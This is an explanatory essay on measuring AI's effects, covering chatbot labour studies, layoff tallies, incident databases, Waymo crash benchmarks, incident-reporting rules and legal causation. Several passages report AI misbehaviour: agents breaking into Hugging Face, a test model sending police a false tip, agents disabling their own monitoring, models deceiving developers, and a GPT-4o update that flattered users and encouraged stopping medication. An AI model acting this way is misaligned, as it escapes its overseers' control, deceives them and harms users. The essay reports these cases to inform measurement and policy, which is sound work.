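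Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. Pay records show that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT came out, so someone who simply compared users with non-users would have wrongly attributed it to AI. After subtracting the earlier gap, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said that they saved more than an hour a day.

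Better workers may be more likely to use chatbots, so the study also repeated the earnings analysis using only the differences in use that came from employers' policies. This analysis, which follows the logic of an instrumental variable, again found no effect. The method works only if encouraging chatbot use doesn't coincide with other changes that affect pay, such as the arrival of a new manager who also gives raises.

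Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point on young workers' share of jobs. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

of a total fall of about 0.6. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction, although it is nearly a quarter.

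The workplace comparison is also partly between more AI use and less AI use. At workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot for work, though only 7% did so daily.

The one change was that chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one. Chatbots may help people change careers, or people in a new job may have more questions to ask. Either way, the result shows that the method could detect a change.

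### Why the two studies differ

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters within exposed occupations |
| Outcomes up to | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main result | Young people's employment in exposed jobs 19% below the path of less exposed jobs | No detectable effect on pay, hours or early-career jobs |
| Main weakness | Includes anything else that hit exposed occupations | Misses effects that adopters and non-adopters share |

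Timing explains part of the difference. The Danish records stop 18 months earlier, when people mostly used chatbots to answer questions and draft text, and the American gap has widened since. A lack of effect in 2024 is weak evidence about the effects of the much more capable systems of late 2026. But timing can't explain all of the difference, because ADP's records already showed a large gap in 2024.

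The studies also measure different things. The American estimate would include a fall in demand for young office workers that had nothing to do with AI. The Danish study compares firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, so it would miss a fall that AI caused equally at both. For example, firms might stop hiring junior programmers because they expect AI to do the work soon. If firms that haven't bought any AI did this as readily as firms that have, comparing them would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero.

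ADP's data don't identify firms, so the American figures can't be split by whether each firm uses AI. As a partial substitute, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and least in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with AI causing the decline, but heavy-use states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

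Newer American work hasn't settled the matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 Census Bureau paper by Tucker that found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, and a 2026 paper by Frank and others that found exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The evidence makes it likely that entry-level hiring has weakened in exposed office jobs, but it doesn't show how much of this AI caused. The Danish results suggest that, up to the end of 2024, little of the weakening was specific to firms that had adopted chatbots.

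### When AI also affects the comparison group

Competition between firms can hide much of AI's effect. Suppose half of an industry's workers are at firms that adopt AI, and employment would have stayed constant without AI. The adopting firms cut 5% of their jobs. They can now charge less, so the other firms lose customers and cut 3% of their own jobs.

| | Adopting firms | Other firms | Industry |
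|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Jobs after | 95,000 | 97,000 | 192,000 |
| Change | −5% | −3% | −4% |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the other firms from the change at the adopting firms. This gives −5 − (−3) = −2 percentage points, or 2,000 jobs lost at the adopting firms. AI actually eliminated 8,000 jobs across the industry, 5,000 at the adopting firms and 3,000 at the others. The estimate therefore misses 3,000 of the jobs lost at the adopting firms and all of those lost at the others.

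If firms that did not adopt AI hired some of the workers whom adopters let go, comparing the two groups would exaggerate AI's effect on employment. Comparing regulated and unregulated mills exaggerates the effect of regulation in the same way when the unregulated mills take business from the regulated ones.

Researchers can look for interference by repeating the comparison at a higher level. In the example, comparing the whole industry with one that AI hardly affects would show the full 4% fall, if the two industries would otherwise have followed the same path. Humlum and Vestergaard did something similar and found that their 11 occupations made up a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived, which suggests that chatbots had not caused a large loss in the comparison group. This check is cruder than their main analysis, because many things besides AI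 can change an occupation's share of the economy.

### What macroeconomic models add

Economists call the effect that adopters and non-adopters share the "missing intercept", because it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's outcomes from the other's. They try to recover it with macroeconomic models, which use equations to describe how firms hire, how customers respond to prices and how workers move between jobs. They then use these models to calculate what the economy would look like with and without AI. The models can include effects that no comparison between firms can isolate, such as lower prices that leave customers with more to spend elsewhere.

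Humlum and Vestergaard use a small model of this kind. In the example above, their method would report no effect if both groups of firms had shrunk by exactly 4%. This is unlikely under their model, because adopters affect other firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes. With reasonable assumptions about how strongly hiring responds to costs, such changes would produce a difference between the groups. But the model links these effects to actual adoption, so it is less useful for ruling out a decline among firms that stop hiring because they expect AI to improve.

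Simpler models estimate the effect on productivity by multiplying two numbers:

gain in productivity ≈ share of total costs that goes on affected tasks × saving on those tasks.

If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 20%, and those tasks make up 5% of the economy's costs, productivity rises by about 1%. If they make up 30%, it rises by 6%. The result therefore depends largely on which tasks are included. This calculation counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products and faster scientific research. The Danish study cites a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. It also cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

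Those are forecasts, but economists can also apply models to what people already do with AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) uses data on AI use around the world to estimate that AI saves labour worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. Saving labour is not the same as producing extra output. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and the value of the saving depends on what those tasks were worth.

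### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

News reports often rely on a simpler figure, the number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count includes only job cuts that a company announced and for which it named AI as the reason.

The count therefore leaves out companies that just stop hiring, which is how the gap in the American payroll data arose. If every firm stopped recruiting graduates because of AI but dismissed nobody, the count would be zero.

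The count can also be too high. A company may prefer to blame AI when the real problem is weak sales, and it may not know how many people it would have dismissed without AI. Even an honest answer can be ambiguous. A company that dismisses workers to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, even if no AI system is doing their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps its own tally of announced job cuts, said in April 2026 that the money for the lost jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

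The monthly figures vary too much to be a good measure of AI's ability to replace workers. By Challenger's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop. In November the number rose to 20,992, out of 75,321 cuts in *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). A few large companies can dominate a month's announcements, and the reasons companies give may depend on which explanations are in fashion.

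Goldman's own model estimated that, as of June 2026, AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, net of any jobs it added there. That is more than twice the average number of layoffs in the count. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, but they are also an effect of AI, and a study of firms that use chatbots would not count them.

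The next recession may make it harder to tell which layoffs AI caused. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman research suggesting that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, they could blame the economy for cuts that AI made possible, or AI for cuts they would have made in any recession.

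## Usage records and incident reports

A tally of layoffs is a count with nothing to divide it by. Most public figures on harm from AI have the same defect, because the two halves of the fraction come from different places. Incident reports count the harms, and companies' usage records supply the exposure. Since people report only some of the harms that occur,

true rate of harm = reports / (exposure × share of harms reported).

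Suppose reports of serious harm from a chatbot rise from 50 to 150 a year, while its users rise from 400 million to 1.2 billion.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 150 |
| Users | 400 million | 1.2 billion |
| Reports per million users | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 20% |
| Actual harms | 500 | 750 |
| Actual harms per million users | 1.25 | 0.625 |

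Reports have tripled, but the reported rate is flat because use has tripled too. The same reports could come with either a lower or a higher true rate of harm, depending on the share of harms that people report. If news of lawsuits against chatbot companies has made people twice as likely to report a harm, as in the table, the true rate has halved. If people had instead lost interest and the share had halved to 5%, the true rate would have doubled.

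The number of victims can grow while the rate falls. In the table, 750 people come to harm in the second year, up from 500, and hospitals have to treat all of them. The size of the fall also depends on the unit. If the average user also spent twice as long with the chatbot in the second year, the rate per hour would have fallen by three-quarters.

### What companies learn from conversations

AI companies have the best exposure data. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study OpenAI published in 2025, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them. By June 2025, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. About 2% concerned relationships or personal reflection.

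*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes Clio, a system that Anthropic uses. Clio takes a batch of conversations with Claude, groups similar ones with a standard clustering algorithm, then has Claude label the groups. Anthropic doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, so the method can turn up uses that nobody expected. In a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that people sought support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with Claude.

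In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Slight differences in method could change estimates this small a lot, as OpenAI itself warned. Suppose the true share of users with suicidal intent is 0.05%, and the classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It will then flag about 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of them will be false alarms. The estimate can also be too low if people hide their intentions or hint at them in ways the classifier misses.

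Even a perfect count would not show how ChatGPT affected these people. Some of the 1.2 million would have been suicidal anyway and turned to the chatbot because it was available at any hour. It may have helped some of them and made others worse. To estimate its effect, OpenAI would need to know how many similar people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, or with a different version of it.

The records also stop when the user closes the window. OpenAI said that an update had cut the share of responses falling short of its standards in these conversations by 65% to 80%. The update improved the model's answers (a first-order effect), but OpenAI did not know what the users did next. Similarly, Anthropic found that people's language tended to become slightly more positive during emotional conversations with Claude, but cautioned that it could not tell whether the improvement lasted.

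Outsiders mostly can't examine these records, but they can sometimes learn some of the same things from public posts. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone watching the forum could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. But people who post on Reddit aren't representative of ChatGPT's users, so the posts aren't enough to tell how common such use was or whether GPT-4o caused the increase.

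### Databases built from news stories

The best-known public collection of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. By October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. The OECD runs a similar monitor that scans news headlines worldwide. *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, published in 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that such databases relied mainly on citizens' reports, volunteers and irregular donations.

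Both collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover, and journalists are more likely to report a fatal crash than a wrong answer that costs someone a week's wages. There was also no agreed definition of an incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Dai and colleagues cite an entry on police in New Orleans who used facial-recognition software that the city had banned. The entry is worth recording, but it describes what the police did and doesn't help anyone judge how well the software works.

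*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI Incident Database against California's mandatory collision reports for self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars in California must report every collision to the state within ten days, as well as how far their cars have driven. Between 2019 and early 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly correlation between the two was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise the correlation much.

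Some of the mismatch is because the database also covers crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising. But with a correlation of 0.12, the database is close to useless for tracking risk. Self-driving incidents also took an average of 170 days to enter the database, so the most recent months will usually look safer than they were.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw counts were flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall. They interpret this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. They may well be right, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

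Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven from which to calculate an incident rate. Abraham and colleagues instead estimated usage from the number of stars that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, counting older stars for less. Stars show that programmers liked a project, but they are a poor measure of how many fake videos people made with it.

Readers still want firm figures. In a 2026 blog post, the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, in the headline of a story about the post, *The Guardian* called it a study and described the fraud as industrial in scale.

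### Asking users what went wrong

Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports directly from the people who use a system or are affected by it. Their opening example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, endorse conspiracy theories, and encourage some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release, but users complained so loudly online that the company withdrew the update within about a week.

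Social media worked in that case because the problem affected almost everyone and the screenshots were funny or alarming. Reports of a fault that affects a few thousand people with an uncommon illness would not spread the same way. Dai and colleagues therefore want each system to have a permanent reporting channel, run by its developer, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a government or charity. Whoever runs the channel would look for patterns across reports and decide in advance which patterns would trigger action. For example, a hospital could collect doctors' corrections to an AI note-taking tool and discover that it tends to get scheduled medicines wrong. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

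Such a channel would have its own biases. People can report only harms they notice, and a loan applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Someone whose chatbot has convinced them that they are a prophet is unlikely to complain, but their relatives might, which is one reason to accept reports from relatives. In the GPT-4o case, some users posted alarming answers they had deliberately provoked, and these are weak evidence about ordinary use.

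### How drug regulators use incomplete reports

Drug regulators have worked with reports like these for decades. They often don't know how many people took a drug or what share of side effects doctors and patients report, so they compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix about others. The same method would work for chatbots. Here are some invented reports:

| | About delusions | About anything else | Total |
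|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Delusions account for 3% of the reports about chatbot A and 1% of those about the others. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

(60 / 2,000) / (100 / 10,000) = 3.

Regulators commonly look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

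The ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on how much a chatbot is used. If chatbot A had twice as many users and so twice as many reports of every kind, delusions would still make up 3% of them. That share would also stay the same if its users were quicker to complain about everything. But a television documentary about chatbot A and delusions would increase only the reports of delusions, which would raise the ratio.

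The ratio can also change when the amount of harm doesn't. Suppose 1,000 of the other reports about chatbot A concerned a billing fault, and its developer fixes the fault. The 60 reports of delusions are now 6% of the total, so the ratio doubles to 6 although no more people have become deluded. If every chatbot caused delusions equally often, the ratio would be 1 and nobody would notice the harm from it.

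A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't show how common a harm is or whether the product caused it. Dai and colleagues give the example of VAERS, the US system for reports of harm after vaccination, which received frequent reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. Officials respond to such a pattern by collecting better data on that vaccine and side effect. A chatbot regulator would currently struggle to do the same, because medical records don't show which patients use chatbots.

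### Self-driving cars

Automated driving has the strongest evidence of any deployed AI, because there are records of both crashes and miles driven, and the resulting crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of automated cars under an order first issued in 2021.

The crash reports are not enough on their own. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't include mileage, that some are incomplete or unverified, that several can describe the same crash, and that some companies learn more about their cars' crashes than others do. California's older reports on how often test drivers had to take over from the software did include mileage, but a company could improve its figures by testing on quiet roads.

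Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
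| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. These figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

How safe a robotaxi fleet looks depends heavily on the human crash rate it is compared with. Waymo calculates this benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark also has to count crashes the same way the fleet does. A fleet operator counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the human rate should be crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two human-driven cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. In the United States in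 2022, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles and 1.9 crashes. Using the lower figure would make a robotaxi look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is more open to dispute. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for this. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. But even without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries aren't adjusted this way, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

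San Francisco matters more because its benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. Multiplying each city's benchmark by Waymo's mileage there shows that San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If San Francisco's benchmark is too high, so is the headline figure. The reductions in Los Angeles (65%) and Phoenix (71%) are smaller but still very large.

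One could also object that the benchmark covers everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from the status quo, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober. The age of the cars seems to make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than humans in the latest cars.

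Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day its cars are on the road, because the official mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo's comparison also doesn't measure how its service has changed the number of injuries. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but without robotaxis, people would not have driven exactly those miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between trips. To know how many injuries Waymo has prevented in San Francisco, we would need to know how its passengers would otherwise have travelled.

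Waymo has an interest in the study's result, and its researchers developed much of the method. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, since only the operator has the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Waymo has done more than most companies to reduce the problem. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and it releases its mileage and the identifying number of each crash so that others can repeat the calculation, but they would still rely on Waymo for the mileage and for the first account of each crash. When Waymo can't get the police report on a possibly serious crash, it marks the severity as unknown. With only three confirmed cases, a few of these could affect the result, though three more would still leave a reduction of 90%.

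*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't rely on any company's mileage data. It uses the crash reports that every operator must file to compare the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have. If automated cars have become especially good at avoiding one type, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The findings agree with Waymo's on junction and single-vehicle crashes, but the method can't show whether automated cars crash less overall.

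A crash type's share of all crashes can also mislead if its rate isn't known. Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers do, but these make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% in the human benchmark. Waymo's share is higher because its cars have cut other types of injury crash by much more.

None of the doubts about the benchmark comes close to reversing the result for injuries. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers on the same streets. The result doesn't apply to driving in snow, which is rare in the cities compared, or to other companies' cars.

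### What the law requires companies to report

Chatbots and AI agents have nothing like the crash-reporting order. The main duties, as they stand in December 2026, are these:

| Rule | Covers | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
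| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

Article 72 of the AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems in use. This monitoring could give evaluators figures on exposure as well as harms, if the Commission's template for monitoring plans requires them. Like Article 73, it will have little practical effect before December 2027 because of the postponement.

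Article 73 requires a company to report an incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have done so. This spares regulators many reports of coincidences. But it means that the company makes the first judgment about causation, and that harms nobody has yet connected to AI will be missing from the record. Drug regulators prefer to receive reports of suspected harms, because a pattern may emerge only when they put many doubtful cases together.

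California's law, SB 53, defines incidents more narrowly. Three of its four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no case so far of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met the standard. Yet one purpose of the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is to generate evidence about the risks of AI for future policy. Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 requires companies to state how much people were using the system at the time, so even complete reports would not be enough on their own to calculate how often incidents occur per use.

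Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. In October 2026, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, tried to fill this gap by telling developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and that it would not tolerate delays. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting system but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

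The next day three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices include keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstructing what the agent did and looking for the root cause.

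The agencies have not agreed on a single definition of a control incident. A National Security Agency press release (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents as significant actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disables its own monitoring on a sealed test computer fits Hoefer's definition, but arguably not the one in the press release. Unless companies agree on which definition to use, nobody will be able to compare their incident totals.

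### Near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, argues that current rules miss the incidents most worth learning from. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make companies share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that the agents broke into and the developers.

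The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models that companies are still training, testing or using internally. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and checks that companies fix what went wrong.

Incident counts are more statistically informative when they include near misses, which are much more common than disasters. Suppose one in every hundred control failures does real damage. If a company's damaging incidents fall from four to two in a year, that could easily be luck, but luck is not a plausible explanation for a fall in control failures from 400 to 200. Counting control failures therefore lets the company or its regulator learn within a year whether a new safeguard works.

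Near misses, which are failures that do no damage, are much easier to overlook or hide than failures that do, so the share that companies report will vary more. A developer that installs better monitoring may find twice as many near misses as before and appear more careless. Counts of near misses are therefore better for tracking one company whose monitoring stays the same than for ranking companies. They are also useful only if near misses resemble the failures that do damage.

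Detection can be slow even when a company means to report. Hoefer describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made little difference, because the deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident.

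Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about incidents, because a candid report of what failed and when the engineers knew could help someone suing the company. GovAI suggests trying a "safe harbour", which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly.

The federal task force has since moved in this direction. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability over cyber incidents for at least 12 months, a month after it threatened companies with unspecified consequences. If the policy works, the number of reports will rise in 2027 even if AI systems behave as they did before. The number could also rise because New York and Illinois will start requiring reports that year and companies will probably have more agents in use. To separate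 these causes, evaluators would need to know how many hours the agents ran and have an independent estimate of what share of incidents companies reported before the policy changed. Regulators could get that estimate by auditing a random sample of companies' logs from 2026, if the companies have kept them.

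## Deciding whether AI caused a particular harm

A chat log might show that a chatbot gave someone bad advice, and a hospital record might show that the person came to harm the next day, but neither shows whether the harm would have happened without the advice. Trials and natural experiments don't settle this for one person either, because they estimate average effects. Courts have long had to answer the same question in cases about railways, drugs and negligent doctors, and they are starting to apply the same tests to AI.

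### The but-for test

Courts usually ask first whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In potential-outcomes notation, Y(1) is a person's outcome with the AI system and Y(0) is their outcome without it, where 1 means harm and 0 means no harm. The system caused the harm if Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. In the 1968 English case Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital, a night watchman who had drunk poisoned tea went to hospital, where the doctor on duty sent him home without examining him. He died a few hours later. The court found the doctor negligent, but also found that the man would have died even with proper care, so the negligence had not caused his death.

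The but-for test gives an absurd answer when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. Suppose the benefits agency's AI tool misreads a claimant's payslip and drafts a wrongful refusal, but a clerk has also mistyped her date of birth, which would have led to a refusal on its own. She would still have lost the money if only one of the errors had been made, so neither counts as a cause under the test. American courts faced this problem when two fires merged and burned down someone's property. In a 1920 Minnesota case, the court held that a railway was liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. Many courts have since asked whether a cause was a "substantial factor", which avoids the absurdity but leaves juries to decide what counts as substantial. The same problem could arise if someone describes a delusion to two chatbots and both endorse it.

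Harms that AI only hastens are also hard to attribute. Suppose a company closes a call centre in 2026 because of AI, but would otherwise have closed it in 2028. An evaluator who asks in 2029 whether the jobs would still exist without AI will find that they would not, but the workers lost two years' pay because of AI. Evaluators can account for this by specifying the date of the harm. Here, AI caused the workers to be without those jobs in 2027, but not in 2029.

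A third difficulty is that people can often find the same information elsewhere. If a chatbot answers a dangerous question and the answer is also on the first page of a web search, the harm might have happened without the chatbot. But the person might not have searched for the answer, understood it and acted on it. The chatbot may also have encouraged them, which search results don't do. To apply the test properly, an investigator has to decide whether to imagine the conversation without the information, without the encouragement, or without either.

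### Developer, deployer and user

Several people's actions can pass the but-for test. Suppose the developer of the benefits tool knew that it misread payslips from one payroll company, the agency had switched off a check that would have caught the error, and the claimant ignored a letter asking her to confirm her wages. If any one of the three had acted differently, she would have got her money. Each therefore counts as a cause of the whole loss, and their shares add up to 300%.

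When several parties contributed to a harm, courts divide responsibility by judging fault, because causation alone can't settle each party's share. Fault depends on what each party knew and could reasonably have done. Developers usually know most about how a model behaves across customers. Deployers choose the instructions, safeguards and setting, and users know their own circumstances. When a small company builds a companion app on someone else's model, the company and the model's developer can blame each other. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so the parties in lawsuits about ChatGPT mostly argue over how much responsibility falls on the user.

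### From group rates to single cases

Courts often rely on rates in groups to judge a single case. Suppose that in a year some harm befalls 2 in 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot and 3 in 100,000 who do. The relative risk is 3/2 = 1.5. The excess fraction is the share of harms among users that would not have occurred without the chatbot:

(3 − 2) / 3 = 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3.

Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant "more likely than not" caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. If the only evidence is the rates of harm with and without the AI system, the relative risk must be above 2 to meet this standard.

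| Harms per 100,000 without | With | Relative risk | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 60% |

This rule can compensate too few people or too many. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's ten million users would come to harm even without using it. With a relative risk of 1.5, 300 users come to harm, 100 of them because of the chatbot, and the company pays nobody. With a relative risk of 2.5, 500 come to harm and all of them can win compensation, including the 200 who would have come to harm anyway.

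Courts could instead award each claimant a share of the damages. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980 for women who had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES in pregnancy. The women couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. If each of the 300 chatbot users received a third of their damages, the company would pay the right total, but almost certainly too much or too little to each person. Courts have mostly kept such rules for special cases.

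The excess fraction is correct only under strong assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding. If people who are already unwell use chatbots more, some of the difference between 2 and 3 would exist even if chatbots had no effect, and the true fraction is below a third. If users start out healthier than non-users, the true fraction is above a third.

A second assumption is that the chatbot protects nobody. The same two rates are compatible with very different effects on individuals:

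| Per 100,000 users | Protects nobody | Protects one | Protects two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed with or without the chatbot | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmed only with it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmed only without it | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rate with the chatbot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rate without it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of users' harms that it caused | 1/3 | 2/3 | All |

Even a perfect trial with millions of people would produce rates of 2 and 3 in every column, so it couldn't distinguish between the columns. So even without confounding, the excess fraction is only a lower bound on the probability that the chatbot caused a given user's harm. This matters for chatbots because a chatbot that encourages some people's suicidal thoughts may well persuade others to get help.

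The fraction is also too low when the chatbot only hastens some of the harms. If it moved the harm to the two people who would have been harmed anyway from November to March, the count for the year is unchanged, although the chatbot affected all three people.

Details about the claimant can move the probability far from the average. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on the 80% of users who use it lightly, and raises the risk for the 20% who use it heavily from 2 to 7 per 100,000. The average is still 3 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7), but the excess fraction is zero for a light user and 1 − 2/7, or 71%, for a heavy one. A heavy user could therefore win in court on evidence that looks too weak when researchers report only the average. However, people in a crisis may use a chatbot heavily because of the crisis, so confounding is likely to be worst in the group with the strongest claims.

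### What the lawsuits against OpenAI allege

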